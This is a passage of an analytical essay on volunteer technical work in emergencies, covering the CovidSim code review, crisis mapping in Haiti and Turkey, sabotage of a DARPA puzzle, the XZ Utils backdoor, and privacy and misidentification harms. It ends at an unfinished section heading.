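Programmers from outside epidemiology repaired and attacked CovidSim, the program behind Report 9. CovidSim simulates individual people who meet at home, school and work. Before the report, it was a single file of about 15,000 lines that researchers at Imperial College London had been extending for a decade. In spring 2020, engineers from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub and the video-game programmer John Carmack helped Imperial reorganise the program for public release. Carmack said he was mostly "a code janitor for a few weeks", according to Imperial's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*. He found the code in better shape than a lot of more modern code. The bugs found were generally in parts of the program that nobody was using.

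Imperial College London released *CovidSim* with a notice, preserved in a copy of the program, that the team was too short of time to accept contributions. Outsiders could report problems or make their own copy. This reduced the time the team spent onboarding volunteers, but it left most programmers who read the code able only to criticise it.

The best-known criticism, *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020), came on 6 May from an anonymous programmer who claimed 30 years' experience, eight of them at Google. Its main objection was that the program could produce different results from identical inputs. Simulations like CovidSim use random numbers to decide, for instance, who infects whom. A starting number called a *seed* fixes the whole sequence, so two runs with the same seed and inputs should match exactly. A team at Edinburgh had found that loading the data in a faster format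 changed the predicted number of deaths after 80 days by around 80,000.

That was a real bug, and Imperial fixed it. But Denim also argued that scientists should retract every paper based on the code, and that governments should stop funding academic epidemiology and leave such work to insurers. Opponents of lockdown took up the criticism, and the MP David Davis questioned what he called "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

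People could test whether the bugs had affected the report. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge computational neuroscientist, ran the cleaned-up program and issued a certificate on 29 May, which CODECHECK (2020) published. His results were identical to those from Imperial's new runs, and most differed from the original report's by less than 5%. The new runs used slightly different population files and averaged ten simulations, while the report had used only one. The University of Cambridge pointed out that Eglen didn't examine the epidemiology. He also didn't test the original program.

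Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) did test it in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*. They reproduced the report's results exactly with the original code, although only on Microsoft's cloud computers. Then they examined CovidSim's 940 numerical inputs, which Denim had mostly passed over. With advice from Imperial's team, they narrowed these down to the 19 that mattered most and ran the program thousands of times with different plausible values for them.

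In one scenario with strong restrictions, Report 9 predicted 8,700 deaths. The cleaned-up program gave 9,500, or 9% more. When the researchers varied the 19 inputs, the average prediction almost doubled, and there was a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as in the report. The assumptions therefore affected the predictions far more than the programming did. Even this wide range of predictions did not match the real epidemic well, partly because the simulated epidemic started too slowly.

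Another re-run, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, found that the program would have forecast the epidemic well with a higher initial R0. After helping to replicate the report, the physicist Graeme Ackland wrote, "It turned out that the experts really are expert." That's a fair judgement of the model's structure and central warning, but its forecasts were not accurate at the time because the initial R0 was too low.

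The programmers had a point about standards. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the code was "not pretty" but not fundamentally flawed. One criticism he listed was that some assumptions were buried in the code, where other scientists could not easily question them. Times Higher Education reports that the British Computer Society saw "no credible evidence" of major problems, but still wanted professional software standards wherever scientific code informs policy. Imperial defended the code by saying that tidying it would have delayed the report. *Technical challenges of modelling real-life epidemics and examples of overcoming these* (Panovska-Griffiths, Waites and Ackland, 2022) accepts that trade-off early in an epidemic, when data is scarce, and recommends slower and more robust modelling later.

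### Which modelling jobs suited newcomers

Newcomers did best at the parts of modelling that were easy to check. After reorganising a program, anyone can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and see whether the answers match. Others can also check how forecasts were scored if the code and forecasts are public, as Gu's were. Forecasting deaths a few weeks ahead worked because the Hub tested everyone's forecasts every week, so it could accept a stranger's model without first judging their competence.

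Displaying results was another task that suited volunteers. *Visualization for epidemiological modelling* describes how more than 20 specialists from 11 universities and two companies offered to draw charts and build visual tools for the Scottish modelling consortium that grew out of RAMP. They split into seven groups that worked alongside the modellers. A modeller can tell at a glance whether a chart misrepresents her results, so checking a volunteer's work takes little time.

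Denim's review is the clearest failure. Denim correctly identified bad programming practice but had no good way to judge how much the bugs affected Report 9, and assumed the worst. An epidemic modeller would have known that a difference on day 80 can arise largely because one simulated outbreak took off a few days before another, and would have looked at the average of many runs before calling for retractions.

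Physicists also got into trouble over what their results meant. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) used CovidSim to replicate the advice behind the first lockdown. The four researchers included an astrophysicist and a particle physicist. The team found that adding school closures to some other measures could increase total deaths. In the simulation, closures protected young people for a while but left more of them able to catch and spread the virus in a later wave, which infected more older people. This result held only if no effective vaccine arrived before that wave.

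But the headline of the University of Edinburgh's press release, *Shutting schools increases Covid 19 deaths study finds* (2020), omitted this condition. The release came out on 7 October, as universities were becoming centres of infection, and one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would apply a similar claim about closing universities to the wave then under way. Britain began vaccinating two months later.

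## Building emergency maps and software

Maps are easier to check than epidemic models, but getting relief workers to use a volunteer map can be hard. Volunteers made two well-known maps of Haiti after the January 2010 earthquake. OpenStreetMap showed roads and buildings, and the UN, aid agencies and rescue teams relied on it. The Ushahidi map showed requests for help, but some relief workers who might have used it didn't know it existed or couldn't see what to do with it.

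### One text message

Someone in a district called Morija Diquini 63 texted 4636, the free emergency number, to say that no aid had arrived. The district is near Carrefour, one of the worst-hit places, on the far side of Port-au-Prince from the airport where the big relief organisations had their base. Its road had been bad even before the earthquake, so relief workers struggled to get there and find out what people needed, let alone deliver it. Two more messages came from other phones in the area at about the same time.

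Haitians heard about the number on the radio and from each other. The main phone network offered to advertise it on every customer's phone, but the organisers declined because they could not have handled the replies. At their peak, the volunteers could process about 10,000 messages a day. If a false rumour had led 1% of Haiti's ten million people to text the number, the backlog would have taken ten days to clear.

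Everyone who texted 4636 got an automatic reply, "message received", in Kreyòl, French and English. The organisers chose those words because they look similar in all three languages and don't promise that help is coming.

A text message doesn't include the sender's location, and few foreign responders could read Kreyòl. So a web form showed each message to one of about 2,000 volunteers, most of them Haitians living abroad. The volunteer typed a translation, chose a category from a list based on the UN's, and clicked on a map if the message named a place. Volunteers who didn't recognise a place could ask in a chat room on the same page. Responders in Haiti could read a translated and located report of the median message less than five minutes after it arrived.

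The US military was the main user, and it told the volunteers which reports it could act on. These included requests for water, urgent medical cases, hospitals short of supplies and children on their own. Responders usually tried to phone the sender to confirm the details. The World Food Programme delivered food to Morija Diquini and reported that about 2,500 people were there.

The Ushahidi map was a minor part of this process. Students, mostly at Tufts University near Boston, checked the category and position of some of the translated messages and published them on the map along with reports from radio, email and social media. They handled about 3,000 of the 80,000 messages, or less than 4%. Fred Michel, a graphic designer in Montreal, processed more than 4,000 on his own.

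The map went online on the evening of the earthquake, but the students didn't start adding messages from 4636 until 19 January, a week later. Some popular stories about the map are therefore wrong, including one in which a text message appeared on it on 17 January while rescuers were watching. Two Haitian volunteers living abroad, one in Montreal and one in France, processed a report from Grand Goâve that helped save two lives, and it went straight to the responders without passing through the map. The US Marines thanked the students for the report, and neither volunteer heard about the rescue until the students blogged about it.

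### How well volunteers sorted and placed the messages

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Volunteered Geographic Information for Emergency Response*, Camponovo (2013) recategorised messages from the Ushahidi map. The volunteers could choose from 8 main categories and 42 subcategories, and could assign several to one message. The table compares Camponovo's results with an earlier independent review and a test of how often Mission 4636 volunteers agreed with each other.

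| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Map volunteers and Camponovo, main category | 50% |
| Map volunteers and Camponovo, subcategory | 27% |
| Map volunteers and the earlier review | 64% |
| 4636 volunteers and each other, emergencies only | 94% |

If every disagreement is a volunteer's mistake, the first three figures mean error rates of 50%, 73% and 36%. The rate is higher for subcategories (73%) than for categories (50%) because there are many more ways to disagree about 42 subcategories than about 8 categories. Someone who files a report of contaminated water under "collapsed structure" has made a serious mistake but still has the right main category, because both are emergencies.

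The gap between 50% and 36% is harder to explain, but the rule for comparing labels could easily produce one that large. Suppose a message needs three labels and a volunteer has an 80% chance of getting each one right. All three will be right only 51% of the time (0.8³), but at least one will be right 99% of the time. A reviewer who requires every label to match could therefore report a much higher error rate than one who requires a single match. The reviewers may also have read the messages differently. Camponovo did the recategorising alone, so some of the disagreements may be his mistakes or reasonable differences of opinion, such as whether to file a message asking for both food and water under food or under water.

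The 94% comes from nearly 2,000 messages that more than one volunteer happened to process. It excludes two categories that volunteers used badly. One was "food distribution", which was supposed to mean that an aid agency was handing out food, but the instructions were unclear and volunteers often used it for people asking for food. A second volunteer's check would not have helped much, because both volunteers were following the same instructions and could agree on the wrong label.

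These mistakes mattered less than one might expect from the percentages. The responders read the translations and often phoned the senders, so a wrong label rarely kept them from learning what somebody needed. When the volunteers fell behind and translated only the messages that looked important, the US Coast Guard asked them to translate everything. A wrong label does more harm on a map, where people may look only at one category or count the markers in it.

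Local knowledge made the biggest difference to speed. An aid organisation later located about 1,000 of the messages again, with better maps and more time. Compared with those positions, the Kreyòl speakers and the students were about equally accurate, but the Kreyòl speakers took a median of under five minutes, including translation, while the students took more than four hours. Someone who grew up in Haiti knows that "Okap" means the city of Cap-Haïtien and can click on it without looking it up. The positions were most accurate when the students corrected the Kreyòl speakers' work, so checking by outsiders was still worthwhile when there was time.

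### Did responders use the map?

The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* says that responders soon began using the map's reports to decide where to send help. Its two authors had worked on the map as students at the Tufts school that ran it. Patrick Meier, who helped launch the map, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the US disaster agency FEMA phoned on the third day to say that the mapping was saving lives and should continue. The map had no messages from 4636 until several days later, so FEMA must have been praising reports from other sources.

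But the map was no use to Andrej Verity, who managed information for the UN's humanitarian office. He was working 18 to 20 hours a day when somebody sent him a link to it, and all he saw was "a bunch of red circles". Two weeks after the earthquake, his office was receiving an email a minute, day and night, and staff had to read each one to find out whether it concerned shelter, health or something else. A map of individual pleas gave them more to read, when they needed to know how many people in each district lacked water and which districts nobody had visited.

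The map was also only one of many places to look for information. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Haiti earthquake* lists nine volunteer websites and services, as well as blogs, besides the portals that relief organisations already used. Many people in the field couldn't open any of them. Satellite data cost one rescue team $6 to $8 a megabyte, so a web page with photographs could cost $2 or $3. *Medical disaster response*, a later review of medical care after the earthquake, reports that US military ships didn't have the bandwidth to use the sites properly. It says the general response to the new platforms was positive, but the main complaint was that they held too much data.

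In *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) set out to measure the map's effectiveness, efficiency and relevance during the first two weeks. They planned to work in Boston and Haiti but cancelled the Haiti trip for lack of time and money, so they couldn't interview the people who had asked for help. They sent the 4636 translators an online survey in English, which was the third language of most of them, about software that most of them hadn't used. Few replied. The evaluators found little evidence that the public map had contributed to responses to 4636 messages. This result is weak by itself, because the evidence would have been in Haiti, but it fits the fact that the messages reached responders directly.

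CDAC Network's *Media, Information Systems and Communities* (2011), a report on communication during the relief effort, came to a similar conclusion. According to Nieman Lab (2011), it found that a limited number of responders used crowdsourced reports, and didn't use them systematically.

The case for the text service itself is stronger. Paul Currion, an information specialist who had worked in humanitarian aid, argued from the map's public data that relief workers could not have acted on most of the messages. Munro, who coordinated the translators, replied in *Evaluating crowdsourcing for humanitarian response* (2010) that Currion had seen only a small fraction of the messages and hadn't asked the responders. Within two weeks, the responders had told the volunteers that they could respond to more messages than they were getting. People rarely ask for more of something they find useless,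 so this is better evidence than later praise.

Munro wrote that the service had helped save dozens of lives that the volunteers knew of, and that responders put the number in the hundreds. Nobody has checked those figures independently. Most of the benefit probably came from sending supplies to places like Morija Diquini rather than from pulling people out of rubble. Munro estimated that paying people to process every message would have cost $200,000 to $300,000, while a search-and-rescue team leader put the average cost of one successful rescue at about $1 million. The comparison slightly favors the text service because it omits the cost of the soldiers and supplies sent in response to the messages. But the volunteers' part was cheap enough that saving even a few lives would justify it.

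The students' effort also tracked news coverage more closely than Haitians' need for help. Their output fell by 80% between the second and third weeks, even though Haitians sent the most messages in the third week. The translators' output fell by only 8%.

Verity later gave the crisis mappers another chance. After Haiti, they worked with him and established aid groups to agree on what data the UN needed, and he told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they had been willing to listen. In March 2011 he invited them to help map the conflict in Libya, so this time a host institution had asked for the map before the volunteers made it.

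### Tracing roads and buildings

OpenStreetMap's volunteers gave relief workers a map, which they already knew how to use. Before the earthquake, OpenStreetMap showed only some of Haiti's roads, and other web maps showed even less. Satellite companies released new pictures of the damaged area, and volunteers traced what they could see. Soden and Palen's *From Crowdsourced Mapping to Community Mapping* reports more than 400 editing sessions in about the first 53 hours.

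Most of the roughly 600 contributors had used OpenStreetMap before, and a handful of people made more than half of the edits. The contributors were mostly an existing community working on a new place, which helps explain their speed. They already knew the editing software and the rules for labelling roads, so they needed almost no training.

By the end of January, OpenStreetMap had more detail in the affected cities than Google Maps or the road data the UN was using, according to a comparison by Muki Haklay, a geographer at University College London. But satellite pictures don't show street names or whether a building is a school. Surveyors in Haiti began adding street names in February, and the Kreyòl-speaking volunteers added local names.

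Relief organisations used the map widely. The UN's humanitarian office and UNICEF both relied on it, and a rescue team from Fairfax County, Virginia, loaded it onto handheld GPS devices. Unlike the Ushahidi map, it worked without an internet connection once downloaded. The volunteers also provided the data in formats the agencies' mapping software could read, so nobody had to retype it.

The map's long-term adoption was more modest. Members of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), which grew out of the response, had spent 52 days in Haiti by July 2010 and trained about 300 Haitians and foreigners. They hoped the government and the agencies would put their survey data into one shared map. Soden, who once sat on HOT's board, and Palen say neither did so as much as HOT had believed possible.

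In Haiti, the mappers coordinated through a mailing list, a chat channel and a wiki page. HOT later built the Tasking Manager, a website that divides an area into squares and shows everyone which ones still need mapping. When a volunteer picks a square, the site locks it so that nobody else works on it. She traces the roads or buildings from a satellite picture and marks the square as finished. A more experienced mapper then checks her work against the same picture and either approves the square or sends it back. If the picture is two years old, both of them will miss a camp set up since then.

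The map's accuracy depends on what volunteers trace. In an earlier test in England, Haklay found that OpenStreetMap's positions were on average about six metres from those of the national mapping agency, which is close enough to find a road. Judging damage from above is much harder, because a building can have cracked walls or a crushed ground floor under an intact roof. After another earthquake in Haiti in August 2021, researchers tested damage mapping with MapSwipe, an app in which volunteers tap on satellite pictures. The best way of combining the volunteers' answers had an *F1 score* of 0.63. This score combines the share of flagged buildings that were damaged with the share of damaged buildings that were flagged. If the two shares were equal, 37 of every 100 flagged buildings would be undamaged, and the volunteers would have missed 37 of every 100 damaged ones. A relief agency could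 use such a map to choose which neighbourhoods to visit first, but not to decide whether a particular house was safe.

Software now does some of this work. After the earthquake near Mandalay, Myanmar, on 28 March 2025, HOT again organised volunteers to map the affected area, and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab ran a damage-detection program on satellite pictures of Mandalay. The program flagged 515 buildings as at least 80% damaged and another 1,524 as 20% to 80% damaged, and the lab said that people on the ground needed to verify the results. A program can cover a city faster than volunteers can, but like them, it has trouble detecting damage that isn't visible from above. Volunteers are probably more useful now for checking the programs' output and adding names and other local details.

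### Software written in a hurry

Sahana, the relief software that volunteers wrote in Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami, is the best-known example of emergency software that stayed in use after the emergency it was written for. Relief organisations reused it after the Kashmir earthquake in 2005, a landslide in the Philippines and an earthquake in Indonesia in 2006, and the Sichuan earthquake in China in 2008. It was also among the volunteer projects used in Haiti. Responders need many of the same lists in different disasters, such as lists of missing people, camps, hospitals and organisations, so each new user could start with most of the work done.

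Keeping Sahana going took much more than the original few weeks of programming. Its developers had sponsors, later set up a foundation to look after the project, and rewrote the system in another programming language. Ushahidi's founders also had outside funding, and used grants of $200,000 in 2008 and $1.4 million in 2009 to hire staff. About 125 programmers have helped maintain the software. Early on, one of them harshly criticised the code in the project's forums, and the founders, some of whom were new to this kind of work, apologised and fixed the problems.

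Many people made maps with Ushahidi's software, but most of the maps received few reports. The Stanford Social Innovation Review counted about 17,000 maps, most of them made by people with no connection to the organisation. When the media-development charity Internews examined more than 12,000 maps on Ushahidi's hosting service, it found that 93% had fewer than ten reports. A map took minutes to set up, but it was hard to find people to send reports and somebody to act on them, which is why Ushahidi's co-founder Juliana Rotich called the platform just 10 to 15 percent of the solution.

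During the pandemic, people wrote far more software than anyone could use. In April 2020 the European Commission organised EUvsVirus, an online *hackathon*, or short programming contest. More than 20,000 people joined and submitted 2,164 projects in a weekend. Judges picked 117 winners, about 5%, and the Commission then tried to match teams with companies, hospitals and investors. Even the winning teams had to finish their projects, find users and pay for upkeep.

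Research on hackathons in general gives some idea of what happens to projects after the event. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues traced the code of 22,183 hackathon projects and found that other projects later reused about a third of the code written at the events. That is better than the usual picture of abandoned prototypes, but reusing code is very different from adopting a working service. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb found that teams that won a hackathon were more likely to continue in the short term. Projects were more likely to last if the team had a wider range of skills and planned to reach more users, and less likely to last if the team worked intensely right after the event. Most of these hackathons were ordinary contests, not responses to a disaster, which could hold people's attention or exhaust them.

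It is hard to tell which projects on GitHub, the website where many programmers share code, are still in use, because a project can stay online for years after its last user has left and a finished tool may need no changes. Rahman and Farhana examined 129 open-source COVID-19 projects on the site, including case dashboards, contact-tracing apps and programs for managing volunteers. They sorted the bugs into eight types, among them wrong data, faulty calculations and security flaws. A dashboard that shows the wrong number of deaths may look as professional as a correct one, so a host institution has to test volunteer software before relying on it.

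In spring 2020, employees of the Canadian company Shopify volunteered to build COVID Shield, a contact-tracing app. The Canadian government used it as the basis for its national app, COVID Alert, which launched on 31 July. Apple and Google had already built the hardest part, a system in their phones that recorded nearby devices without revealing who owned them. The government also supplied its own developers and a security review. Government backing gave the app users and maintenance, but Alberta and British Columbia never adopted it, and the government closed it in June 2022.

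### The disaster map in Turkey

On 6 February 2023, two large earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria. People trapped in collapsed buildings, and their relatives, posted addresses and pleas for help on Twitter. Within hours, Turkish programmers opened a Discord server and began building Afet Harita ("disaster map") to map those posts for rescuers.

The volunteers automated much of what the Kreyòl speakers had done by hand in Haiti. Many people had posted screenshots of messages, so one program extracted the text. A language model then picked out the city, district, street and building number, and another program turned the address into a point on the map. Another model sorted the posts by need, such as rescue, food or shelter. At first the volunteers had no labelled examples, so they used a commercial language model. They then labelled real posts and trained smaller models.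 They used a public registry for models and datasets so that people who had never met could share their work and compare results.

The Turkish map needed people to remove duplicates and confirm addresses, however good its language models were. Programs could read posts far faster than people, but they couldn't phone the sender. Many people reposted the same plea, so one family could appear on the map many times. Posts also stayed online after rescuers had reached the building or after it was too late. A wrong building number could send a team to the wrong ruin during the few days when people could still be rescued alive.

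The map also depended on Twitter, which its makers didn't control. On 8 February, while people were still under the rubble, the authorities restricted access to Twitter for about half a day. Haiti's volunteers had a more reliable channel because they had arranged their number with the phone companies.

No one knows how many people Afet Harita helped to rescue. Neighbours, relatives and rescue teams were also passing addresses to each other, so a rescue at an address on the map might have happened without the map. The volunteers published their code, so the next group can build on it, but a program trained on Turkish addresses would need new training examples to work in another language.

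### Adapting a tool or writing a new one

Volunteers usually do better to adapt a tool that somebody already maintains. Earlier users have found many of its bugs, its maintainers can answer questions, and it may already export data in a format that the host institution uses. If the volunteers leave, somebody else can still fix it. The organisers of 4636 chose old technology because they didn't want to test new software on people whose lives might depend on it. Text messages, web forms and online chat were well over a decade old, and even OpenStreetMap had been running for six years.

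Adapting an existing tool also helps keep data in one place. After the Haiti earthquake, the programmer Tim Schwartz quickly built a website for missing people, but Google and others were collecting names too. Another registry, however well written, would have made the search harder, because a mother looking for her son might already have had to check every list, and he might have registered on one she never saw. Schwartz's records went into Google's Person Finder, and volunteers copied in details from blogs and social media so that families could search them together.

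Building a new tool makes more sense than adapting an established system when the need will be short. Suppose a group can write a simple web form in two person-days, but maintaining it takes half a person-day every day. Adapting an established system takes six person-days at the start, because the volunteers have to learn it, but only half a person-day a week afterwards. In this invented example, the new form takes less total work for about the first nine days, and the established system takes less after that. For the same reason, VaccinateCA was right to start with a spreadsheet and to replace it when the work went on for months.

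Writing new software can also be right when the existing tool doesn't fit the job. Ushahidi's software rejected reports without coordinates, which was reasonable for a map but meant it couldn't handle messages that hadn't been translated yet. None of the established relief systems could give thousands of strangers one message each to translate, so the 4636 volunteers quickly adapted the missing-persons website. In the third week they moved to CrowdFlower, a commercial service for small online tasks. When volunteers in Pakistan needed a different kind of crowdsourcing system after the 2010 floods, Ushahidi's developers told them its platform wasn't suitable and looked for help elsewhere.

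## Sabotage, leaks and harm to bystanders

Volunteers who check each other's work catch most honest mistakes, but they have much more trouble with deliberate sabotage. Honest volunteers can also do serious harm by publishing the whereabouts of people in danger or accusing the wrong person of a crime.

### A rival on the puzzle board

In October 2011 DARPA, the US military's research agency, shredded five handwritten documents, posted pictures of the pieces online and offered $50,000 to the first team to reassemble them. A team from the University of California, San Diego entered two weeks late with a virtual puzzle board on which anyone could move any piece. More than 3,600 people joined, according to *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*, and they solved three puzzles in four days. On the third puzzle, when someone broke a correct join by mistake, another user usually restored it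 within two minutes.

Then a software engineer, whom the article calls Adam, began taking the fourth puzzle apart. He was competing in the same contest and had noticed how few restrictions the site had. By then, 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the puzzle over 38 hours. Adam destroyed nearly all their progress with 416 moves in 55 minutes, about 1% of the moves and 2% of the time. He began by scattering joined pieces. When other users put them back, he heaped pieces on top of one another, so people had to unstack them before looking for matches. To help honest users, the team had added a tool for moving many pieces at once, and Adam later used it to build bigger heaps.

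Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist, spent six months reconstructing the attacks from the site's records. He analysed the attacks with Manuel Cebrian, who had worked on the San Diego entry. They could measure how well users coped on their own in only one attack, a small one that the team hadn't noticed. In 133 seconds, one attacker made 190 moves and broke 88 correct joins. Sixteen users then needed 628 moves to restore 86 of them. Together, the users spent about eight times as long on the repair as the attacker had spent on the attack.

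The team twice restored the board from backups, but progress stayed slow. Losing the users' enthusiasm did more harm than losing the joins. Almost everyone who had worked on the fourth puzzle came back at least once, but they did far less, and no new productive players joined. Users now took about ten times as long to recover from a setback, and in the remaining two weeks they completed only about a tenth of the puzzle.

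The team blocked Adam's accounts and internet addresses, but he opened new accounts and connected through a neighbour's wifi. The team then made registration compulsory, stopped users from stacking pieces and allowed only one move every 30 seconds. By then many users had given up. The team thought it faced many attackers, partly because Adam claimed to have recruited an army, but Stefanovitch found that two people had done almost all the damage. The site had not limited how much of other people's work a newcomer could undo. If it had locked each join after several users confirmed it, Adam could have disrupted only the unfinished parts.

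An open project should expect somebody like Adam. Suppose one volunteer in 1,000 is hostile. The chance of at least one hostile person among 3,600 volunteers is:

**1 − 0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97, or 97%**

Among 50 volunteers, it is only 5%.

Contests are especially risky because rivals gain when a team fails. In an earlier DARPA contest to find ten balloons, the winning team received more than 200 reported sightings, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some fakes came with convincing doctored photographs. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013), a mathematical model of such contests, concludes that crowdsourcing suits tasks where an attack does little damage. The model probably overstates the risk of sabotage in disaster relief, since few people stood to gain from ruining a road map of Haiti, but in a war, volunteers have enemies who would gain from sabotaging their work.

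### Two years of earning trust

The attack on XZ Utils was much slower. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system depend on it. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began offering small improvements. According to *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), Tan mostly worked on documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny, but also reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

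In spring 2022 two newcomers to the project's mailing list complained that progress was too slow and pressed Collin to accept another maintainer. The attackers had probably invented both. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Tan was publishing releases by the end of the year, and bug reports went to both Tan and Collin. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, found that Tan began approving changes without anyone else's review only ten months after writing a first contribution.

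In early 2024 Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Only eight of Tan's many changes were malicious. Collin confirms in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* that one essential part was only in the release packages Tan prepared, not in the public code. Even someone who read the public code carefully would not have seen the whole attack.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who did not consider himself a security researcher, discovered the backdoor on 28 March, 33 days after the first infected release. He had noticed logging in was using too much processing power. The infected versions had reached only test editions of Linux, and nobody is known to have used the backdoor. Collin still had to review almost three years of changes, and he published clean versions two months later. The project had 19 active developers during the last stage of the attack, and 322 people turned up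 afterwards.

Promoting people who do good work is normally sensible, and the COVID Tracking Project found some of its best staff that way. It failed here because only Collin was in a position to check on Tan, and he was short of time and energy.

In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, refused a similar approach. Several unfamiliar people had emailed asking it to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" and to make them maintainers. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) lists the warning signs, including strangers who endorse each other and a false sense of urgency. These signs are harder to use in a crisis, when the urgency is real and most of the volunteers are strangers. The alert's more useful advice is that a second developer should review every change, even a maintainer's, and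 that projects should limit who can publish a release.

Some of the newer technical defences would not have stopped Tan. In May 2026 Debian, a major version of Linux, announced that it now blocks new packages that outsiders can't reproduce (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Reproducing a package means building it from the same source files and checking that the result is identical. This can expose tampering during the build, but Tan had tampered with the source files that Debian received. A tool written after the attack, backseat-signed, addresses this more directly by helping people trace a package back to the project's public code. Other users wait a few days before installing updates, as Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*. That helps when somebody spots an attack quickly, but a few days would not have been enough for XZ.

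Nealon also tested whether a program could find people like Tan. It searched 1,996 contributors to XZ and similar projects for those who quickly began approving their own changes without review. It flagged Tan and three others who had innocent explanations, such as one who had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person. Nealon chose the filters knowing that they had to catch Tan, so the program would probably do worse against an unknown attacker. A project could use it to decide whose changes to read again, but not to accuse anyone.

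### Publishing where people are

Some of the text messages sent to the number 4636 in Haiti reported children who were alone. If a public map shows where such a child is, a trafficker can use it as easily as a relief worker can. The students put some of the 4636 messages on the Ushahidi map, which anyone could open, and the automatic reply to senders hadn't asked whether they agreed to publication.

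It isn't clear whether anyone came to harm as a result, because the map's evaluators never interviewed the senders.

The translation system exposed less, perhaps by accident. It gave each volunteer one message at a time, so a dishonest translator couldn't simply download the whole collection. Even Fred Michel, the prolific volunteer in Montreal, saw only about 5% of the messages.

Crisis mappers were more careful by March 2011, when the UN asked for a map of the conflict in Libya. They kept the full map behind a password for relief organisations. A public map left out personal details and ran 24 hours behind, so it was less useful to anyone hunting for a particular person. The delay did the public little harm, because the people who had to act quickly were using the full map.

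Leaving out names doesn't always hide who a report is about. A message about a pregnant woman in the blue house beside a particular church identifies her to her neighbours. Even if volunteers later delete the report, other people may still have copies.

### Accusing the wrong man

After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, Reddit users set up a forum called FindBostonBombers. They searched for "suspicious" people and sent what they found to the police, according to IBTimes UK's *Boston Marathon Bombings*. They also posted their suspicions publicly.

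On 18 April the FBI released pictures of two suspects without naming them. That night, Reddit users decided that one of them looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Columbia Journalism Review's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) describes how the accusation spread from Reddit to Twitter and Facebook, where his family ran a page asking for help to find him. Tripathi was already dead when he was accused. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sunil Tripathi body found; Brown student was misidentified in Boston bombing* reports that the university's rowing crew found his body in the water the following week.

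Users also named a "Mike Mulugeta". In The Atlantic, Alexis Madrigal, who later co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, traced the name to an officer who had spelled out "Mulugeta" over the police radio, saying "M as in Mike". A widely shared tweet said the police had named both Mulugeta and Tripathi as suspects, but Madrigal could not find Tripathi's name in the radio recordings.

Professional journalists made similar mistakes. The New York Post put two innocent teenage runners on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", as WJCT's *Social Media's Rush To Judgment In The Boston Bombings* (2013) recounts.

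Even a very careful crowd would have accused many innocent people. If the photographs showed 5,000 people, two of them bombers, and volunteers wrongly suspected only 1% of the innocent, they would accuse about 50 innocent people. Even if they also spotted both bombers, 50 of their 52 suspects, or 96%, would be innocent.

Reddit apologised to Tripathi's family in private and then in public. In a statement quoted in Colorlines' *Reddit*, it admitted that some of the activity had "fueled online witch hunts". A private way to send tips would have prevented most of the harm. Volunteers could still have searched their photographs and passed them to the police without publishing anybody's name.

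### The CTI League

The COVID-19 CTI (cyber threat intelligence) League, a group of security specialists, tried to avoid such problems by choosing its members. It formed on 14 March 2020 to protect hospitals from hackers during the pandemic. Its four founders did not expect it to grow beyond their friends (The Washington Times, 2020), but by the end of March it had nearly 400 members in more than 40 countries (Menn, 2020).

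Amarillo College's *Chris George tabbed for COVID Cyber Threat Intelligence League* calls the group "trust-based, invitation-only", but people could also apply. The League accepted George, who had more than 20 years' experience in computing and security. By late April it had more than 1,400 vetted members, so it must have admitted over 30 a day on average. Vetting that fast can confirm that somebody works in security, but it probably can't show much about their intentions.

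In its first report, the CTI League said it had helped take down 2,833 criminal "assets" on the internet, 17 of which impersonated government bodies, the United Nations or the World Health Organization. It also found more than 2,000 security weaknesses in healthcare institutions in over 80 countries and warned the institutions directly or through officials. The League describes the takedowns as lawful, which spared its members the legal risks that volunteers take when they break into computers. These counts don't measure how many attacks the League prevented. The warnings to healthcare institutions may have done more lasting good than the takedowns, because criminals can quickly replace a fake website.

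The League also worked on disinformation about the pandemic, which led to a dispute. In November 2023 the journalists Michael Shellenberger, Alex Gutentag and Matt Taibbi published documents that they said came from a whistleblower, and accused the League of helping governments censor lawful opinions, including opposition to lockdowns. A volunteer group's internal documents are better evidence of what its members planned than of what officials ordered or social media companies removed, so the accusation of government censorship needs more support. But the League had chosen its members for their skill in security, which helps them show that a website steals passwords but doesn't qualify them to decide which opinions about lockdowns are disinformation.

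Another pandemic group, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, kept to the narrower job of publishing lists of malicious web addresses for security products to block. It left takedowns and detailed profiles of criminal groups to others. Sophos' *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), an organiser's account, says this scope suited volunteers who have little time and come and go. The narrow scope also made mistakes easier to correct, since the group could remove a harmless website from its list.

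### What each entry check costs and stops

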